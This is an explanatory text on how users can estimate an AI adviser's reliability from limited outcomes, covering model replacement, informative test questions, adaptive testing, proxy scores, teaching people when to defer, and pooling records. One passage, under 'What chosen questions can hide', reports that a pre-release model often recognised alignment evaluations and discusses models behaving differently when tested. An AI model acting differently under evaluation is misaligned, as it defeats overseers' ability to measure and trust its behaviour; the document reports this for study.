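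Missing outcomes can also make an adviser look more reliable than it is. Suppose a lender follows an AI that approves 40 of 100 loan applications, and 36 of those borrowers repay. Of the 60 applicants it rejects, 24 would have repaid. The AI is right in 72 of the 100 cases, but the lender sees outcomes only for the approved loans, where the AI is right 90% of the time.

### A budget of outcomes

Even a careful user can collect only so many outcomes before the adviser changes. Suppose someone asks an AI five questions a week and checks a random 30% of the answers, and the developer replaces the model after 26 weeks. That gives

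5 × 0.3 × 26 = 39 outcomes

Thirty-nine outcomes are less than half of the 83 needed to tell an adviser who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time. To keep the chance of passing an 80% adviser below 5%, the user must demand at least 36 right answers out of 39, and a 90% adviser will manage that only 44% of the time. An adviser would have to be right 94% of the time to have an 80% chance of passing. To collect 83 outcomes, the user would need 55 weeks at the same rate, or would have to check 64% of the answers. Agreement needs no checking, so all five questions a week would count, but collecting the 900 required would take almost three and a half years.

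The 39th outcome also arrives just as the model becomes unavailable, too late to help the user decide whether to rely on it. Halfway through the model's period of availability, the user has about 20 outcomes.

Delay reduces the budget further, because only questions that the user asks early enough produce an outcome in time:

outcomes = questions per week × share checked × (weeks in service − weeks of delay)

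If each outcome takes eight weeks to arrive, the user sees 27 outcomes before the replacement instead of 39, and only seven or eight by the halfway point. If each takes six months, the user learns nothing before the replacement unless some earlier sign can substitute for the outcome.

Late outcomes are often unclear as well. Jones and colleagues point out that the result of a job application or a business decision depends on many things besides the advice. If 20% of such results are wrong about whether the advice was good, the user needs 359 of them, which would take more than four years at this rate.

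### When a new model arrives

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during Jones and colleagues' research, so they used GPT-5 in the fourth experiment. The dates in the two models' version names are only 23 weeks apart, but the models behaved differently on the same questions. GPT-4.5 flattered participants in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6% of conversations and made misleading statements in 66%, while GPT-5 never conceded and made misleading statements in 84%. Someone who had learned to spot GPT-4.5's errors by its flattery or its tendency to back down would have had to start again with GPT-5.

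An old record still has some value if the new model is likely to resemble the old one. Suppose that hit rates are near 80% and typically differ by s from one model to the next, in either direction. A record of n outcomes with the old model is then worth about

1 / (1/n + s²/0.16)

outcomes with the new one. If s is five percentage points, the 39 old outcomes are worth 24 new ones, and if it is ten points, they are worth 11. However long the old record is, it can never be worth more than 64 outcomes in the first case or 16 in the second. A user who doesn't know about the replacement will count the old outcomes in full, unless they habitually forget old evidence.

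With a new model every 26 weeks and 39 new outcomes for each, the user's evidence eventually levels off. By the end of each model's service, it is equivalent to about 73 outcomes if successive models differ by five points, or about 51 if they differ by ten. At this rate of checking, the user never reaches 83 outcomes.

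## Choosing test questions that carry more information

A user who can check only 39 answers before the developer replaces the model can learn more by choosing which 39 to check. An outcome helps the user decide between two hypotheses about the model only to the extent that they predict different results. If the model would almost certainly get a question right under either hypothesis, a right answer does very little to help the user decide between them.

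This example has two new advisers, A and B, unrelated to the appliance company's. A is right 90% of the time on every kind of question. B is right on 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones. Four in five questions are easy, so B is also right 90% of the time overall. Counting right answers will therefore never distinguish the two, but a person who also notes whether each question was easy or hard can tell them apart.

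Suppose the adviser is really B. A mistake on a hard question is 4.2 times as likely from B as from A (42% against 10%), while a right answer is 1.55 times as likely from A. The information per outcome, the average gain in the log likelihood ratio, is therefore

0.42 × ln(0.42/0.10) + 0.58 × ln(0.58/0.90) = 0.348

Someone who starts at even odds needs a total of ln 20, or about 3, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of B.

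| Questions | A's hit rate | B's hit rate | Information per outcome | Questions to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 90% | 98% | 0.051 | 58 |
| Random mix | 90% | 90% | 0.111 | 27 |
| Hard only | 90% | 58% | 0.348 | 9 |

These counts are averages, and luck matters a lot over nine questions. Four mistakes in nine hard questions give odds of about 35 to 1, but three mistakes give only about 5 to 1. If the adviser is A, reaching 20 to 1 takes about 12 hard questions or 25 random ones.

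To save outcomes this way, the person has to know beforehand which questions are hard and suspect this particular weakness. Answers to hard questions may also take longer to check. A hard question carries about three times as much information as a random one, so choosing hard questions saves no time if each answer takes more than three times as long to check.

### Questions on which advisers disagree

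Someone choosing between two advisers can find informative questions without knowing which are hard. They can ask both the same questions and look up the right answer only where the two disagree. When the advisers agree, they are both right or both wrong, so looking up the answer can't show which is better.

In the earlier paired comparison of a 90% adviser with an 80% one, exactly one adviser was right on only about 15 of the 108 shared questions. If each question has two possible answers, the advisers disagree only on those 15, so the person can look them up and skip the other 93. With more possible answers, both advisers may be wrong in different ways, which could add about nine lookups. Both advisers still have to answer all 108 questions, but getting an AI's answers usually takes much less work than finding out the correct ones.

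The disagreements show which adviser is better, but not how good either one is. To estimate a hit rate, the person also has to check some answers the advisers agree on.

For some scores, such as F1, the cases on which two systems disagree may not be enough to show which system ranks higher. F1 combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its alarms that are right. It is a ratio, and cases on which the systems agree add the same amounts to both systems' numerators and denominators, which can reverse the ranking. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) compares 3,200 pairs of classifiers on sets of 500 cases. Labeling the disagreements first and adding other cases as needed took about 121 labels per pair instead of 500, or 75 with a tolerance of 0.01.

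*Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) describes a similar problem for someone who wants the adviser with the lowest error rate in its worst group. Suppose only adviser X is right on 10% of older patients' questions, and only adviser Y is right on 10% of younger patients' questions. If both are also wrong on another 20% of older patients' questions, X's worst-group error rate is 20% and Y's is 30%. If those shared mistakes are on younger patients' questions instead, X's is 30% and Y's is 20%. The advisers disagree on the same questions in both cases, so testing only those questions can't show which adviser to choose.

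When there are many candidates, the most useful questions are those that the likely winners answer differently. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, use this idea to choose questions. They collect every candidate's answer to every question and start by giving each candidate the same probability of being the best. For each question, they calculate the average similarity between pairs of answers, weighted by those probabilities. They then look up the correct answer to the question with the lowest average, raise the probability of the candidates whose answers were closest to it, and repeat.

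Suppose two chatbots each have a 45% chance of being the best and a third has a 10% chance. If the first two give different answers to a question and the third agrees with one of them, the weighted similarity is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. If only the third gives a different answer, it is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The rule selects the first question because its weighted similarity is lower.

In tests on 23 datasets with 156 models, the rule needed up to 81.8% fewer lookups than the strongest rival method to find the best model, though the typical saving was smaller. The "best" model was the one with the highest score on a pool of 200 to 1,000 questions. When two models are nearly equal, the higher scorer may have been lucky, and no way of choosing among the same questions can correct that.

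*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) also uses the candidate models' agreement as a provisional answer key, to make a first estimate of how well each model handles each category of case. The method then looks up the correct answer for whichever case should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. Across 26 tasks, it needed fewer than 25 lookups more than half the time to find a model within one percentage point of the best.

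The method also failed badly on some tasks. Kay and colleagues added up how far the chosen model fell short of the best one over the first 100 lookups. This total was six times as large as with random questions on one language task, and 2.3 times as large on a task about toxic comments. Most cases in these tasks belonged to one category, and the method was slow to recognise this. On the language task, it ended up choosing a model that gave the same answer every time.

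### Difficulty and discrimination

A tester who has many earlier advisers' results on the same questions can measure how informative each question is, usually with item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) gives the example of a very easy maths problem. The problem can't distinguish a moderate student from a strong one, because both will solve it, but it may distinguish two weak students.

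A common version of the theory gives the chance P of a right answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the adviser's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the question's discrimination, which measures how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. An adviser whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

The Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), measures how precisely the adviser's ability can be estimated from one outcome. It is highest when P, the adviser's chance of answering correctly, is 50%. Outcomes vary most at that point, but P is also most sensitive to differences in ability, and the gain from this sensitivity outweighs the added variation. With a = 1, the information is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.02 at 98%. Doubling a question's discrimination, a, quadruples its information if P stays the same.

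This reference's standard comparison is between an adviser who is right 90% of the time and one who is right 80% of the time. Telling them apart takes 83 outcomes. On the theory's scale, the first adviser is 0.81 units above the second. On harder questions with the same discrimination, they would be right 60% and 40% of the time, and telling them apart would take 38 outcomes.

Forecasting researchers have used item response theory mainly to weight questions after their outcomes are known. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) applied it to 241 people who forecast 157 world events for the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a US forecasting tournament. When estimating a forecaster's skill, they gave more weight to Brier scores on events that better separate skilled forecasters from unskilled ones. On this measure, the average superforecaster did 2.09 standard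 deviations better than the other forecasters, compared with 1.55 on plain Brier scores.

The weighted estimate lost nearly all of its advantage when predicting later performance. Among 130 people who continued for a fourth year, it explained 39% of the variation in that year's Brier scores, compared with 37% for plain Brier scores from the earlier years. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's own analysis of 515 forecasters from the same project, item response estimates from one half of a person's questions correlated only 0.22 with accuracy on the other half, while standardised Brier scores correlated 0.74. They also measured accuracy with a standardised Brier score, which favours Brier scores as the predictor, but the gap is large.

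Tournament organizers also can't use these weights to choose next month's questions, because they learn an event's difficulty and discrimination only after many people have forecast it and the result is known. Testers can, however, reuse factual questions and stored test cases with new advisers.

### Tests that adapt to the adviser

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) explains that the tester first gives all the questions to a large, representative group to estimate each question's properties. The test of a new adviser then starts with a rough guess at its ability. After each answer, the tester updates the estimate and asks the remaining question that gives the most information at that ability level.

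*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes the stopping rule, which ends the test when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a chosen limit. The standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a discrimination of 1 and a limit of 0.3, the test takes 45 questions if the adviser has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, but 124 if it has a 90% chance.

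Adapting the questions to the adviser matters most when advisers differ widely in ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) followed a language model through its training and found that the most informative questions in one benchmark were very easy early in training and very hard later.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested several ways to shorten the evaluation of a working AI agent that answers questions about data. The full test had 519 questions and took about three hours. The study estimated the questions' properties from 287 earlier runs and tried the shorter tests on 287 later ones. With 100 questions, the score from an adaptive test that allowed for several kinds of ability differed from the full-test score by 1.97 points on average, compared with 2.94 for a random sample. A random sample would need about 180 questions to do as well. A simpler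 adaptive test with a single ability scale was off by 2.92 points, almost the same as the random sample of 100.

Strong and weak advisers can both score near 50% on an adaptive test, because the test selects questions that the adviser has about an even chance of getting right. A person can't read the hit rate directly from that score, so She and Lin used the fitted model to predict the answers to the questions they hadn't asked.

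In the end they deployed a simpler method. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took one typical question from each. With 100 questions, the result was 2.65 points off the full score, and every version of the agent took the same test. *Are We Testing Too Much* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that adaptive tests take longer because the questions must be asked one after another, and that scores are harder to compare when models answer different questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that a fixed set, on the other hand, will give some models questions that reveal little about them.

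Merkle and colleagues' results also suggest that a well-chosen fixed set can capture much of the benefit. They gave 170 people 20 tests of reasoning and numeracy, along with forecasting questions. All the tests together took about 103 minutes, and the average score correlated 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. A fixed selection of the tests that provided the most information per minute took 17 minutes and correlated 0.61. A simulated, fully adaptive version put the tests in nearly the same order for everyone.

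### Checking likely failures more often

A person who wants to know an adviser's overall hit rate can also estimate it more precisely by asking a larger share of hard questions, provided they weight the results. If they check adviser B's answers to 100 random questions, the estimated hit rate has a standard error of 3 points. If they check 53 easy and 47 hard answers instead, B will get only about 79 right, but weighting each group by its share of ordinary questions, as in the earlier example of doubtful answers, brings the estimate back to about 90%. The standard error falls to 2.1 points, as precise as about 200 random answers. The person has to know what share of ordinary questions is hard and roughly how the error rates differ.

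The potential saving is larger when failures are rare. Suppose an adviser makes a serious error in one answer out of 1,000, and a warning sign, such as an unusual drug combination, appears in 5% of all answers and 90% of those with serious errors. Checking 400 answers with the sign and 600 without it estimates the error rate about as precisely as checking 3,700 answers chosen at random.

Checking too many marked answers and too few unmarked ones loses this advantage. With 900 marked answers and 100 unmarked ones, the estimate is no more precise than one from 1,000 random checks. Each unmarked answer then represents so many others that a single error among the 100 would raise the estimated rate by almost a full percentage point, nearly ten times the true rate.

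A method called Active Testing automates the choice. It uses a second model to estimate where the tested model is likely to be wrong, samples those cases more often, and weights the results so that the estimate of reliability is right on average. Kay and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind vary widely until a person has collected many labels. When they used the method to choose among models, it did better than random sampling on 16 of their 26 tasks and worse on the other ten. This was a hard test because Active Testing was designed to measure one model, not to pick the best of many, but it shows that weighting doesn't guarantee that a person will need fewer labels.

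### Getting answers without the wait

For forecasts and other advice about the future, waiting for the outcome can be a bigger burden than checking it. A person can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened but that the adviser doesn't know about, or shorten it by asking about events only days or weeks away.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues combined the two. In autumn 2025, their AI agents used news articles and company forecasts to write about 14,000 questions due to resolve by the end of the year, and kept 1,499 that passed a series of checks. Other agents collected evidence on each question in October, and in January the system looked up the results. An expert who checked 100 of these results found four errors, so the error rate is probably about 5%. With that error rate in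 the answer key, the standard comparison needs 120 outcomes instead of 83. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question.

Because the researchers had stored the October evidence, they could also test Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released after they collected it. They gave the model the old evidence and a false date. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.179 for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing on stored evidence can give a new model a long record in an afternoon.

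The method assumes that the adviser hasn't already learned the answers. If its training data included them, the test measures memory instead of foresight. An adviser that is right 80% of the time but has memorised the answers to half of the questions will score 90%. A person can look for leaked answers by comparing the adviser's accuracy on events from before and after its training data ends. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 157 outcomes in each group with a one-sided test, but a new model has few later events to be tested on.

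Short-horizon questions avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers yet, but they are informative about longer forecasts only if skill carries over from short ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, in which calibration on short-term questions correlated 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones. The correlation was 0.44 for the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't. A good short-term record is therefore some evidence about the quality of long-term advice, but limited evidence. Questions about the same few weeks may also depend on the same news. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 121 of the 1,499 questions concerned diplomacy over the Gaza war.

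Proxy scores use a good consensus estimate in place of the outcome, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. If the adviser gives a probability of q and the consensus is c, the proxy score is (q − c)², and lower is better. If c were the true probability, this score would equal the lasting penalty in MacKay's decomposition of the Brier score, and luck would not affect it.

A real consensus is only approximately right, but its random errors add far less noise to the scores than the luck in a yes-or-no outcome does. With ordinary Brier scores, it took 785 outcomes to show that an adviser who correctly says 50% is better than one who says 60%. Proxy scores can show this with about 31 questions if the consensus typically misses the true probability by ten points, in either direction at random.

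That calculation assumes the consensus has no systematic bias. If the consensus is 60% whenever the true probability is 50%, an adviser that also answers 60% will get a perfect proxy score no matter how many questions the person adds. An adviser can also score well by copying the consensus, and one that is more accurate than the consensus will lose points when it correctly disagrees.

The evidence from human forecasters is encouraging. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, proxy scores on one half of the questions had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the other half, compared with 0.74 for scores based on real outcomes. With only each person's first forecast on a question, which is available almost at once, the correlation was still 0.52. They also cite work by Witkowski and colleagues that compared pairs of forecasters. The one with the better proxy score over 30 questions was more accurate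 on other questions about 65% of the time. Another study they review found proxy scores slightly better at spotting poor forecasters than strong ones, as one would expect if the best forecasters sometimes know more than the crowd.

### What chosen questions can hide

Questions chosen to test one suspicion can be useless for testing another. Suppose a person asks only hard questions and concludes that the adviser is B. The adviser could instead be C, which is also right on 58% of hard questions but on only 80% of easy ones, so its overall hit rate is 76%, compared with 90% for B. Hard questions alone can't distinguish the two. Including a few random questions from ordinary use would protect against missing a weakness that nobody thought to test for. Someone who sees mainly hard cases may also form too low an opinion of the adviser because of how people learn from selected examples.

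Difficulty ratings can also go out of date. They are based on advisers that a tester has already seen, and a new model may fail on questions that were easy for every earlier one. The fixed sets from She and Lin transferred to five other families of agents without new estimates, but those agents faced the same 519 questions.

Test questions may also reveal that they are a test. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual. But if it behaves differently, the results describe only its behaviour during tests, and asking more questions of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

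Someone testing an adviser for their own use can reduce these problems by taking questions from their own past work. An accountant could use last year's client questions, in their original wording, now that the tax office has ruled on them. These questions look like ordinary use because they came from real clients, and if the accountant has kept them private, their answers are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

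## Teaching people with selected examples and shared records

An accountant who has tested a chatbot on last year's client questions can tell a colleague in one sentence that it is right on 90% of questions about salaries but only 40% of those about foreign income. Measuring these rates to within ten percentage points takes about 35 outcomes for salaries and 92 for foreign income. The colleague learns both rates without checking any answers. But the sentence helps only if the colleague believes it, remembers it and recognises a foreign-income question when one comes up. In experiments, many people fail at one of these steps.

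### How an algorithm chooses the examples

A lesson can also consist of worked examples. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) presents an algorithm for choosing them. The algorithm includes a model of the learner, because an example is useful only if it changes what the learner would do.

In this model, a person starts with a default rule for when to follow the AI. Each example adds a local rule, "follow" or "don't follow", which the person applies to every case similar enough to the example. If several examples resemble a new case, the closer ones count for more. If none do, the person uses the default rule.

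The designer needs a set of cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the learner gets each kind right. The algorithm tries every case as the next example, with different limits on how far that example's rule extends. For each option, it calculates how many mistakes the imagined learner would make over the whole set. It adds the example that prevents the most mistakes, then repeats the process.

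Suppose the accountant's chatbot gets 50 questions on salaries, 30 on foreign income and 20 on inheritance. It is right 60% of the time on inheritance, and the colleague is right 70% of the time on all three topics. The table shows the mistakes to expect after one example.

| Example on | Its rule | If the colleague follows the chatbot by default | If the colleague ignores it by default |
|---|---|---|---|
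| (no example) | | 31 | 30 |
| Salaries | follow | 31 | 20 |
| Foreign income | don't follow | 22 | 30 |
| Inheritance | don't follow | 29 | 30 |

For a colleague who follows the chatbot by default, the algorithm selects the foreign income example first and the inheritance example second, which reduces the mistakes to 20. A colleague who ignores the chatbot by default needs only the salaries example.

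A colleague who concludes from the foreign-income example that the chatbot is bad at tax in general will do all the work alone and make 30 mistakes, which loses nearly all the benefit. To prevent this overgeneralization, Mozannar and colleagues show two contrasting cases with each example, one on each side of the rule's limit, and ask learners to write the rule in their own words.

The algorithm picks one example at a time, which doesn't always produce the best set. But if learners never extend a rule to cases where it is wrong, the algorithm achieves at least 63% of the improvement that the best set of the same size would bring.

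In a simulation with learners who followed the model exactly, four chosen examples raised accuracy at classifying images from 91.0% to 96.3%, while eight random examples raised it to 95.3%. Lesson designers benefit more from knowing where a learner makes mistakes than from knowing the learner's default. In another simulation, learners given 30 examples ended up 6.4 points short of perfect choices when the designer knew both, 6.9 points short when the designer didn't know the default, and 13.5 points short when the designer didn't know where the learner made mistakes. Learners who had no lesson were 16.7 points short.

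Research on how people generalise gives the model mixed support. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements in which someone estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise it, which fits the idea that an example teaches people only about similar cases. However, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) finds that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Perhaps one answer on an unrelated topic is too little to change an estimate, but people apply a general impression formed over many answers to every topic.

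### What the lessons achieved

Mozannar and colleagues tested their method on 150 online workers in three groups of 50. A simulated AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages on 11 topics. It was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. The main group worked through nine examples, each from a different topic, and then faced 15 new questions without feedback. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

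If the topics were equally common, someone drawing questions at random would need about 17 to cover nine topics, so choosing the examples roughly halves the number needed. A lesson can save much more with a more realistic AI. If the AI were right 90% of the time on strong topics and 60% on weak ones, a person would need about a dozen outcomes per topic to tell the strong topics from the weak ones, whereas a lesson can include each topic's hit rate.

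Half of the main group (25 of 50 people) wrote down the right rules, compared with 14 of 50 in a group whose examples came from an older method. The main group scored 58 out of 100 on average, the same as a group that had no lesson but could see the AI's answers before deciding. Within the main group, people who wrote down the right rules averaged 63, and the rest averaged 54. That gap may overstate how much understanding the lesson helped, because careful people are more likely both to find the rules and to answer well.

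A follow-up paper, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), put the rules into words for the learner. An algorithm searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group and revised its description using cases that the first version wrongly included or left out.

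Participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs. They all first read a card listing the AI's average accuracy (78%), people's average accuracy (72%) and the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image. One group then took lessons, each with an example, feedback, a rule and the AI's accuracy on similar images. This group judged 20 new images with 82.6% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for people who had only the card. With 50 people per group, the 5.4-point gain has a margin of error of almost four points. A third group took lessons with feedback but no written rules and reached 80.4%, which is too close to both results to tell whether the rules helped.

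The same approach did not help people answer exam questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They scored 74.4% with lessons and 75.0% without. The model alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 53%, so people probably had little to gain from learning when to ignore it.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that joint accuracy is the wrong test, because someone who knows that the AI will fail may still not know the answer. They gave 20 people the same lessons about GPT-3.5 and asked them, before and after, whether they would use it for each of 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating its failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But everyone saw the same questions twice and there was no control group, so some of the gain may come from practice.

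The lessons also made participants worse at anticipating failures on some topics. Their success rate fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning, apparently because they applied warnings that didn't fit, though it rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts. Each figure is based on only a few questions.

Stringham and colleagues suggest teaching people about a weakness only if it accounts for a large share of the AI's errors and the AI fails often enough on the problems it affects. With a minimum error rate of one in three, they found five such weaknesses for GPT-3.5 on 4,900 school maths problems, but only one for the newer GPT-4o. At least four of the five warnings would therefore have been out of date for someone who had switched models.

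### Introductions and explanations

Many introductions describe an AI without showing whether its answers were right. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, gave each of 418 people in Britain one of five introductions to an AI that estimates whether a skin lesion is melanoma. One had no examples. Three had two example predictions, either both confident, both unconfident or one of each. The fifth had one confident and one unconfident prediction, with a warning that rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. Participants then rated the AI's predictions for 15 lesions without learning the true diagnoses.

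Only the introduction with the warning reliably changed the ratings of individual predictions, compared with the introduction without examples. Confident and unconfident examples had the same effect. None of the introductions changed general trust in the system once the researchers accounted for how much people trusted AI beforehand. The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

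Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The cases explained about a third of the variation in calibration, and the introductions only about 3%. But calibration here means the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance. Because the AI performed differently on different sets of cases, calibration could differ between sets even if people's ratings did not. The cases explained 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions another 5%.

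*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate an explanation must be for people to learn from it. Its 200 participants saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had labelled A or B, depending on whether the curve contained a certain peak or valley. A coloured band marked the part that supposedly decided the label. In each of 20 training trials, participants predicted the label and then saw the AI's choice. They then made 20 more predictions without feedback.

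When the band was exactly in place, participants correctly predicted 69% of the test labels. When it overlapped the deciding part by 85%, 70% and 55%, they correctly predicted 62.5%, 54% and 52.5%, respectively. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between 69% and 62.5% could be due to chance. Even with perfect explanations, only 14 of 51 people could name the rule afterwards. A lesson that directs learners slightly away from the right feature may therefore teach them almost nothing.

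The table shows what each kind of introduction changed. It leaves out the study by Baer and colleagues because that study measured neither people's estimates of the AI's reliability nor their reliance on it.

| Introduction | Judgement of the AI | Reliance on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nine chosen examples (Mozannar and colleagues, 2021) | half found the right rules | 55% of questions, against 49% without a lesson |
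| Rules for traffic lights (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) | not measured | 26% of images, against 17% |
| Rules for exam questions (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) | not measured | no change |
| Rules for exam questions (Stringham and colleagues) | better at anticipating failures | only stated intentions |
| Example predictions for skin lesions (Ventura and colleagues) | no reliable change | not measured |
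| The same with a warning about limits (Ventura and colleagues) | changed ratings of single predictions | not measured |

Better beliefs don't necessarily change behaviour. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that feedback can fail because people don't revise their beliefs, revise them too little, or revise them but keep relying on the AI as before. It suggests different remedies, such as a running summary of the AI's performance for people who don't revise their beliefs, and clearer links from belief to decision for people who revise them without changing their choices.

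### When most of the examples are failures

Because such lessons concentrate on failures, learners may come to think that failure is common. That mistake could lower their accuracy by more than the lesson could raise it. Adviser B from the previous section is right on 98% of easy questions and 58% of hard ones, or 90% overall. Suppose a learner is right on 85% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones. The learner would score 90% by following B everywhere and 92.4% by following it only on easy questions. But if a lesson of ten hard questions convinces the learner that B is right only about 60% of the time on everything, the learner will stop using it and score 82%.

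Seeing more failures makes people less willing to use an AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and participants also saw a summary of the failure rate. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks, where each success paid 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

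If people bid only to maximize their expected winnings, these bids imply that they saw a 54%, 48% and 42% chance of success. The observed success rate fell by 40 points between the first group and the last, but the implied expectation fell by only 12. An ideal statistician would react this weakly to ten outcomes if their prior belief carried the weight of about 23 outcomes. The bids are only a rough guide to belief because they also reflect caution about losing money and doubts about writing a good prompt. Still, they suggest that people keep some confidence after seeing a few extra failures in a short lesson.

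People also seem to consider how many chances an AI had to fail. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that marked people near railway tracks, and their ratings depended on both the number of misses and the number of chances to miss. Still, missing even a barely visible person lowered the rating by about 30 points.

Both of Mozannar and colleagues' lessons included the AI's failures, yet participants used the AI somewhat more after them. The lessons also covered the AI's strengths and tied each failure to a particular kind of case, so the results don't show how a lesson made up only of failures would affect reliance.

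Economists call this error selection neglect, which means treating selected evidence as if it were a random sample. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) discusses an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which most participants either ignored the selection entirely or corrected for it fully. If learners split evenly in this way after the ten hard questions, half would think B was right about 60% of the time and half 90%. Almost nobody would hold the average estimate of 75%, and a teacher who looked only at that average would miss that half the class was about to stop relying on a good adviser.

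The natural remedy is to state the AI's overall accuracy alongside the examples, for example, "These ten questions come from the hardest fifth, and the adviser is right 90% of the time overall." *Mislearning from Censored Data* predicts that clear reminders of selection will reduce the error, but doesn't test this. The traffic-light experiment fits the prediction, because everyone had read that the AI was right 78% of the time and the lessons didn't reduce reliance. But since no group took the lessons without seeing that figure, we can't tell from the experiment whether the figure made the difference.

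### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

A stated accuracy figure may lose its influence once people see the AI at work. Mozannar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect quickly shrank after people had observed the model. Ventura and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the wider literature, but add that early information can still anchor later impressions.

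A stated figure may help people little even when they see no outcomes. In the experiment with faces described earlier, it didn't make people's final judgements more accurate.

How to combine the two figures depends on how well the stated one applies to the user's questions. Suppose a developer reports 80% accuracy on 1,000 questions, and a user then sees five right answers out of ten. If the user's questions are of the same kind, the best estimate is still 80%, because ten more outcomes hardly change it. If accuracy typically differs by five points between the developer's questions and a user's, the 1,000 outcomes count as much as about 60 of the user's own, by the earlier formula for a record from an older model, and the best estimate is 76%. If accuracy typically differs by ten points, they count as much as 16, and the best estimate is 68%.

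It can therefore be sensible for people to rely heavily on their own experience when a developer's test looks little like their work, but it is a mistake when the published record covers the same tasks and the same version of the AI.

An overall track record helps a person decide whether to use the adviser at all, while a set of examples helps them decide which answers to double-check. Berger and colleagues examined trial-by-trial data from three studies and found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI only when informative signals were available. A lesson can point out such a signal at the start. Without that help, participants in *Learning to Trust* had to see dozens of outcomes to work out even a very strong pattern.

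### Pooling outcomes

Users can also build a track record themselves by combining their results. Suppose 1,000 people each check ten answers from an adviser that is right 80% of the time. Each person's score has a standard error of 13 percentage points, too large to tell 80% from 90%. If all 10,000 outcomes are independent, the combined score has a standard error of 0.4 points.

The gain is greatest for rare failures. If the adviser makes a serious error in one out of 1,000 answers, about 990 of the users will see no such error in their ten answers, and about ten will see one. No user can tell from ten answers whether the rate is one in 100 or one in 10,000. The combined record contains about ten such errors, which narrows the estimate to between 0.5 and 1.8 per 1,000.

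Pooling also saves time. Twenty colleagues who each check 1.5 answers a week can collect the 83 outcomes in less than three weeks, while one of them alone would need 55 weeks. Even a small office can therefore finish long before the developer replaces the model.

Users should pool their counts of right and wrong answers rather than their estimates of reliability. Suppose 1,000 users each start out expecting 90% accuracy, give that expectation the weight of ten outcomes, and then see eight right answers out of ten. Each user's estimate is now 85%. Averaging the estimates still gives 85%, because it counts the same initial expectation 1,000 times. Adding up the outcomes gives the correct 80%.

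Pooling works only if people report their outcomes honestly and completely. If users report half of the wrong answers they find but only a tenth of the right ones, an adviser that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 64% of the time, however many users take part. Users can avoid this bias by deciding which answers to report, such as the next ten, before checking them.

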